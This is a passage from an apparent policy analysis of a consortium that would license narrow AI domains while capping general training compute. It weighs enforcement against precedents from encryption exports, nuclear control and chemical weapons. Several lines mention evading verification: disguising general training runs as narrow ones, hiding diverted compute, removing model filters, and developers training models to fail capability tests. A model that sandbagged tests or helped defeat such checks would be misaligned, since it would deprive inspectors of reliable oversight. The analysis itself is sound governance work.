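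Small narrow models fall outside the scheme. That does no harm if members are happy for anyone to build them, but it is a problem for dangerous biological models, which can be small. A single H100 could reach a special limit of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, the figure that the old American ratio would imply, in about 12 days, and inspectors would not find such a run by watching data centres.

### A limit that loosens every year

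Better methods weaken any fixed limit on computation. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a run at the limit could after t years do what once took

10<sup>24</sup> × 3<sup>t</sup> FLOP

After three years, that is 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is within the range Aguirre gave for the leading models of early 2025, and nobody would have broken the rule. Finke likewise says of caps in general that even one set below the size of ordinary runs would not stop progress, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

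To hold ability constant, members could lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> after three years, and to 10<sup>22</sup> after a little over four. But the draft does not require monitoring of clusters that can do that much computation in a week. Baker and colleagues conclude that no one can prevent a given ability forever in this way. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while people prepare defences against abilities that will later become cheap to train. Restrictions on research might slow the decline in the computation needed, but an opening that encouraged research on narrow AI would weaken their effect.

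Better training methods don't loosen a domain line in quite the same way, because a better method for training protein models still produces a protein model. But they do make diversion more dangerous. After three years, the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that the driving company could divert would achieve as much as 27 times that amount does today. Progress might also help the inspectors. If the compute needed to train driving models fell at the same rate, the company would need only 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for the same model and would no longer need a carve-out. Members should therefore reduce the size of carve-outs over time, though companies would much rather use the compute they save to build better models.

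### Policing a subject or a size

A cap with no exemptions is much easier to enforce. If nobody may train above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, then anyone who trains one model on 1,600 chips for 73 days is breaking the rule, whatever the subject. Inspectors need only the number of chips, the hours and good evidence that the chips were training. An exemption for narrow AI makes some runs of that size legal, so a cheat could pass off a general run as a narrow one.

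| Check | Plain cap | Domain line | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count and locate chips | Needed | Needed | Feasible now at large sites; uncertain at small ones |
| Tell training from inference | Very useful | Little use where training is allowed | At least 99.9% of windows on one chip (Kimpson); at least 96% of unhidden runs in simulation (Kimpson and colleagues) |
| Account for all computation | Needed | Needed, and more precisely | Proposed; repeated calculations leave a large gap |
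| Prove which data the model used | Not needed | Needed | Works on models of up to 2 billion parameters (Liu and Sharma) |
| Judge what the data are about | Not needed | Needed | Proposed; no measured error rate |
| Test abilities during training | Optional | Needed as a second check | Tests exist, but developers can train models to fail them |

The comparison slightly overstates the disadvantage of domain lines, because few real proposals use a cap alone. Scher and colleagues would inspect code and data for every run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so their inspectors would already have much of the access that a domain line requires. A consortium that adopted a similar system would need less extra work to enforce a domain line. A cap is also simple to relax, since members can raise one number in steps, as Finke suggests.

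A cap on computation and a rule based on a model's domain are also likely to produce different mistakes. An honest developer may slightly exceed a cap because it misjudged the computation, and officials can settle the matter by checking the records. Under a domain rule, the company and the inspectors may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a model that explains its driving in fluent English is a driving model. None of these experiments measured how often inspectors would misclassify such models.

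Members could reduce the risk by combining the two rules and limiting the size of each narrow permit. Let L be the amount of computation that would be dangerous in a general model, and d the largest share of a permitted run that could go missing unnoticed. The largest safe permit is then

S = L / d

If L is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and inspectors would notice the diversion of more than a tenth of a run's compute, S is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the driving company's permit is just acceptable. If repeated calculations could hide an amount equal to half of the declared run, S falls to 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The hospitals' scan reader, at 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, would then be too large, even though reading scans is clearly a narrow task. A government with several permitted projects could also divert a little compute from each, so members would have to apply the limit to the combined total of each country's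 permits. They could start with small permits and enlarge them as the accounting improved.

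## What happened when other controlled technologies were opened one use at a time?

Nobody has opened AI development one field at a time, but governments have drawn similar lines around other technologies. Between 1997 and 2000, the United States freed exports of strong encryption for banks, then for a few other industries, and then for almost everyone. A 1946 American plan would have given an international authority the dangerous parts of nuclear work and left the safe parts to nations. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets companies make toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, subject to inspection. Encryption is the closest precedent, because officials tried to open a general technology by field of use and much of that technology was software.

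### Encryption for banks first

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of n bits has 2<sup>n</sup> possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month. At that rate, a 56-bit key would take

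2<sup>56 − 40</sup> = 65,536 months

or about 5,500 years. A 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> months.

The U.S. government restricted exports of strong encryption so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages, although Americans could use encryption of any strength at home. The State Department licensed most of these exports as munitions until the end of 1996, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) brought civilian products under the Commerce Department. Companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a single government review. For two years they could also export 56-bit products if they promised to work on key recovery, a feature that lets officials with legal authority read encrypted messages.

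The opening then went sector by sector. Most of the permissions required a one-time review of the product, and none covered seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

| Date | Foreign customers | Key length |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 (announced) | Banks and their customers | Any, for products made specifically for financial transactions |
| September 1998 | Banks and other financial institutions in about 45 countries | Any, including general-purpose products |
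| December 1998 | Insurers, health organisations and online merchants in about 45 countries; subsidiaries of American companies | Any |
| December 1998 | Everyone | 56 bits, with no promise about key recovery |
| January 2000 | Companies, individuals and other non-government users | Any |
| January 2000 | Everyone, including governments | Any, for retail products |

According to the Commerce Department, financial products did not need key recovery because banks already had strict legal obligations and a good record of giving investigators access to transactions. The encryption itself was no safer than any other. Diffie and Landau point out that a system good enough for a billion-dollar transfer is indistinguishable from one good enough for a top-secret message.

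Officials therefore had to write the limits into the permissions. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), issued in September, let foreign banks use strong general-purpose products to communicate with their customers, but did not let the customers use them to communicate with each other. The Bureau's second *Encryption Items* (1998), issued in December, let online merchants use such products to take orders, send invoices and sell airline tickets, but not for general messaging or joint research. The health sector included hospitals but, as the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) had specified, excluded makers of drugs and biochemicals, presumably because some of them could also make weapons.

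The Commerce Department's export bureau enforced these rules, with advice from the security agencies. In the USIS Washington File's *Transcript* (1998), William Reinsch, the official in charge, described the one-time review as a check that a product was what its exporter said it was. For exports that still needed a licence, the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) records 1,749 applications processed in fiscal 1999, of which officials approved 1,517, returned 212 without a decision and refused 20. The refusal rate of about 1% may understate the controls' effect, since companies may not have applied when they expected a refusal.

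After the review, the government relied on exporters to report who had received their products. PECSENC (1999), an advisory committee of exporters, privacy groups and law enforcement officials, called this nearly impossible for mass-market software, which reached users through several layers of resellers. The committee suggested that a company could comply by submitting the entire medical directory of each eligible country, from which the government would learn almost nothing.

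Software companies also built the line between permitted and restricted uses into their products. In September 1997, Microsoft (1997) announced a system that switched on 128-bit encryption when a customer's browser connected to a bank with a special digital certificate. The University of Cambridge's *Server Gated Cryptography* explains that Microsoft and Netscape shipped browsers with the strong encryption included but disabled by default. By mid-October, McKay's *Fortify for Netscape* (1997) was offering a free program that gave export versions of Netscape's browser full-strength encryption on every site.

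### Why the sector lines gave way

Each sector that gained access made it harder to refuse the next. PECSENC wanted the government to add power companies, telephone networks, transport and friendly governments, many of which had as good a claim as insurers. It also wanted merchants to be able to protect their whole business, because shoppers could not trust a company that encrypted its orders but left its internal systems exposed. It warned that mass-market products were hard to control once even a few sectors could have them.

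The US government dropped its sector-based rules for encryption exports in September 1999. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, described the old rules at the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999) as "enormously complex", with different treatment for different countries, industries and strengths of encryption. He said this led to mistakes and security risks. *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999) proposed replacing the rules with a review before sale, reports after export, and a power to refuse sales to foreign governments and armies. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) then merged the sector permissions into a general one. The special treatment had lasted about 32 months for banks, counted from its announcement, and 54 weeks for insurers,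 hospitals and online merchants.

Complexity was only part of the reason the United States loosened its export controls on encryption. Diffie and Landau give most weight to the internet, which greatly increased demand for encryption and made software harder to contain. Open-source programmers, who publish their code for anyone to use and change, had no finished product for officials to license. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security, and manufacturers would not build it if they could not export it. European governments were also moving towards looser rules, partly because they suspected the United States of spying on their companies.

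Congress and the courts added pressure to loosen the controls. By 1999, five House committees had reported a bill to do so, although two of them had made it much more restrictive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In May 1999, a federal appeals court struck down restrictions on publishing encryption source code because they violated free speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place.

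Foreign competition also weakened the case for controls. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) cites a 1999 survey that found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. That count does not show how good the products were, and the export bureau still maintained in early 2000 that only a few countries could make highly sophisticated encryption.

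Most of these pressures would also have weakened a simple limit on key length, and the general limit did rise from 40 bits to 56 before it largely disappeared. The episode shows that limits based on sector add definitions, exceptions and paperwork, and that officials can tire of them quickly, but it does not prove that they are weaker than limits based on size. Even the simpler rules of 2000 required judgement. Reinsch admitted that reviewers could not tell a retail product from a custom one by looking at the disk, and Diffie and Landau report continuing friction over customers such as partly state-owned telephone companies.

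A consortium should expect the same widening. If it opened scan reading for hospitals, then insurers, drug companies and makers of health apps would ask why they had to wait. The browser lock is an even closer parallel. A company that sold a general model with a filter restricting it to insurance claims would give every customer the full system, and anyone who worked out how to remove the filter could share the method. If software will leave the developer's computers, it is safer to build it without the restricted ability.

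The comparison with encryption is too pessimistic about enforcement. The United States controlled only its own exports, whereas a consortium's members would all ban reserved development at home. A single programmer could also write strong encryption, while training a leading general model takes thousands of chips that inspectors can look for. But the comparison is too optimistic about what happens if the controls fail. The security agencies could tolerate losing the limits on encryption, and Hamre planned to pay for new ways of gathering intelligence. If a published AI model helped someone start a pandemic, a bigger research budget would come too late to prevent it.

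### Safe and dangerous nuclear work

In March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US State Department published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. People usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that produced it, and David Lilienthal, who led the committee's consultants. The consultants included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

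The Acheson-Lilienthal Report classed three activities as dangerous: supplying uranium and thorium ore, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in a quality and quantity suitable for bombs, and making the bombs. It proposed reserving these for an international Atomic Development Authority and letting nations and private companies use radioactive tracers in medicine and research, run small research reactors, and generate power with specially treated fuel.

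The authority would enforce the line mainly by owning the dangerous facilities. The consultants did not trust a system in which nations ran such facilities and inspectors tried to judge their intentions. If only the authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what its owner intended. A simple cap on training runs has the same advantage over a rule about their subject matter. The consultants also wanted the authority to do its own research, so that its staff would know as much as anyone who might try to break the rules.

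Power was the difficult case because reactors and bombs use the same materials. The consultants hoped to solve this by denaturing the fuel, which meant mixing in a form of the same element with a different atomic weight. The fuel would still work in a reactor but would not make an effective bomb by the methods then known. They conceded that a country with a complex plant and considerable skill could reverse the process, and that new methods might one day make denatured fuel dangerous even without reversing it. The authority would therefore have to keep reviewing the line between safe and dangerous work.

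Many readers took more comfort from denaturing than these warnings justified. In April, the State Department released a statement by a group of scientists explaining that no control system could safely rely on denaturing alone. Denaturing has worked fairly well for uranium, since a country with ordinary reactor fuel would have to enrich it further to make a bomb, but it failed for plutonium. In 1962, the United States successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains much more of the unwanted isotopes than weapon designers prefer.

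The line never came into force. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that added penalties no country could veto. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted every country to ban and destroy such weapons first. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The dispute was mainly about the veto and who would disarm first, so the plan's failure is weak evidence about whether the line was in the right place. A consortium would face a similar dispute if it asked countries to stop their own work while a rival still had the most capable systems.

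Removing dangerous subjects from a model's training data is the closest AI equivalent of denaturing, but it is much easier to reverse. Restoring denatured fuel would have taken an industrial plant, whereas Maiwald and colleagues filled the gaps in their protein models very cheaply. A country would also have had to process every new batch of fuel, but a model only has to be restored once and can then be copied worldwide.

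The plan's control of raw materials applies better to AI. AI chips are a scarce physical input, like uranium ore, and a consortium that controlled their supply could limit large training runs without judging anyone's motives. But the consultants were planning for an industry that hardly existed. Companies already own millions of AI chips, and capable models are already public, so a consortium would not control everything dangerous from the start.

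### Toxic chemicals and permitted purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research. The types and quantities must also fit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore store chlorine to treat water, though using it in a bomb is banned. The treaty does not reserve toxic chemicals for an international body, because ordinary industry depends on them. Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War, is also used to make plastics.

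A rule about purpose gives inspectors no obvious place to start, so the treaty adds three graded lists of chemicals, called schedules. They determine which plants a government must declare to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and which of those plants OPCW inspectors may visit routinely.

| Group | Example | Declaration required above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
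| Schedule 1: little or no use except as weapons | Sarin | Almost any production; one tonne in total per country | Any declared plant |
| Schedule 2: a significant risk, with limited commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration amount |
| Schedule 3: made in bulk for industry | Phosgene | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
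| Most other organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 for some types | 200 tonnes a year |

The lists and the general rule each cover gaps in the other. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, yet using it as a weapon is still illegal. Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but the attack still broke the treaty because nobody could claim a peaceful purpose for it. Members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 with effect from June 2020, so a treaty with only a list would have left them legal until then.

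In ordinary industry, an inspection is fairly limited. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, the company gets five days' notice and the visit normally lasts no more than a day. Inspectors check that the plant matches its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The company can cover equipment that would reveal trade secrets, and the inspectors can set their instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty. The treaty also caps the number of these inspections. A country with S declared sites in the two groups receives at most

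N = 3 + 0.05S, or 20 if that is lower

inspections a year. In a country with 1,000 such sites, inspectors could visit only one in fifty. Any member may also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including places that it has not declared, but no member used this power in the treaty's first quarter-century.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's distinction between permitted and banned uses has lasted much longer than the one for encryption, and by July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of all stockpiles declared by members. The convention has been less effective against governments that decide to cheat. OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces used both chlorine and sarin after Syria joined in 2013. Routine factory inspections were never likely to stop a government that was willing to use chemical weapons on its own citizens.

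Members of a consortium could copy the combination by publishing graded lists of AI systems, with stricter reporting for genome design than for weather, and adding a general rule that any large training run is illegal unless it serves an opened purpose. The test of types and quantities would be especially useful because inspectors could object to excess data without having to prove a secret plan. For example, ten trillion tokens of web pages would be far more than a company needed to build a COBOL translator, even if it sincerely intended to build one. The general rule would also cover dangerous systems that nobody foresaw when writing the lists, such as the catalyst model that turned out to be good at designing nerve agents.

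Inspectors would have a harder job with AI, however, because developers can fool the tests of how general a model is, whereas a chemist can identify sarin in a sample. The treaty can also ignore small amounts of most industrial chemicals, because a few kilograms will not supply an army. But even one hidden copy of a dangerous model is a threat, because someone can make a million more from it. Members could apply the quantity test to the chips and computation used in training, but they would have to apply the purpose test again whenever someone modified the finished model.

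Chemical manufacturers also had less to lose than AI companies would. They helped negotiate the convention and broadly supported it, because it left almost all of their products legal and outlawed a use few of them wanted. A consortium would ask AI companies to give up general-purpose systems, which bring in most of their money.
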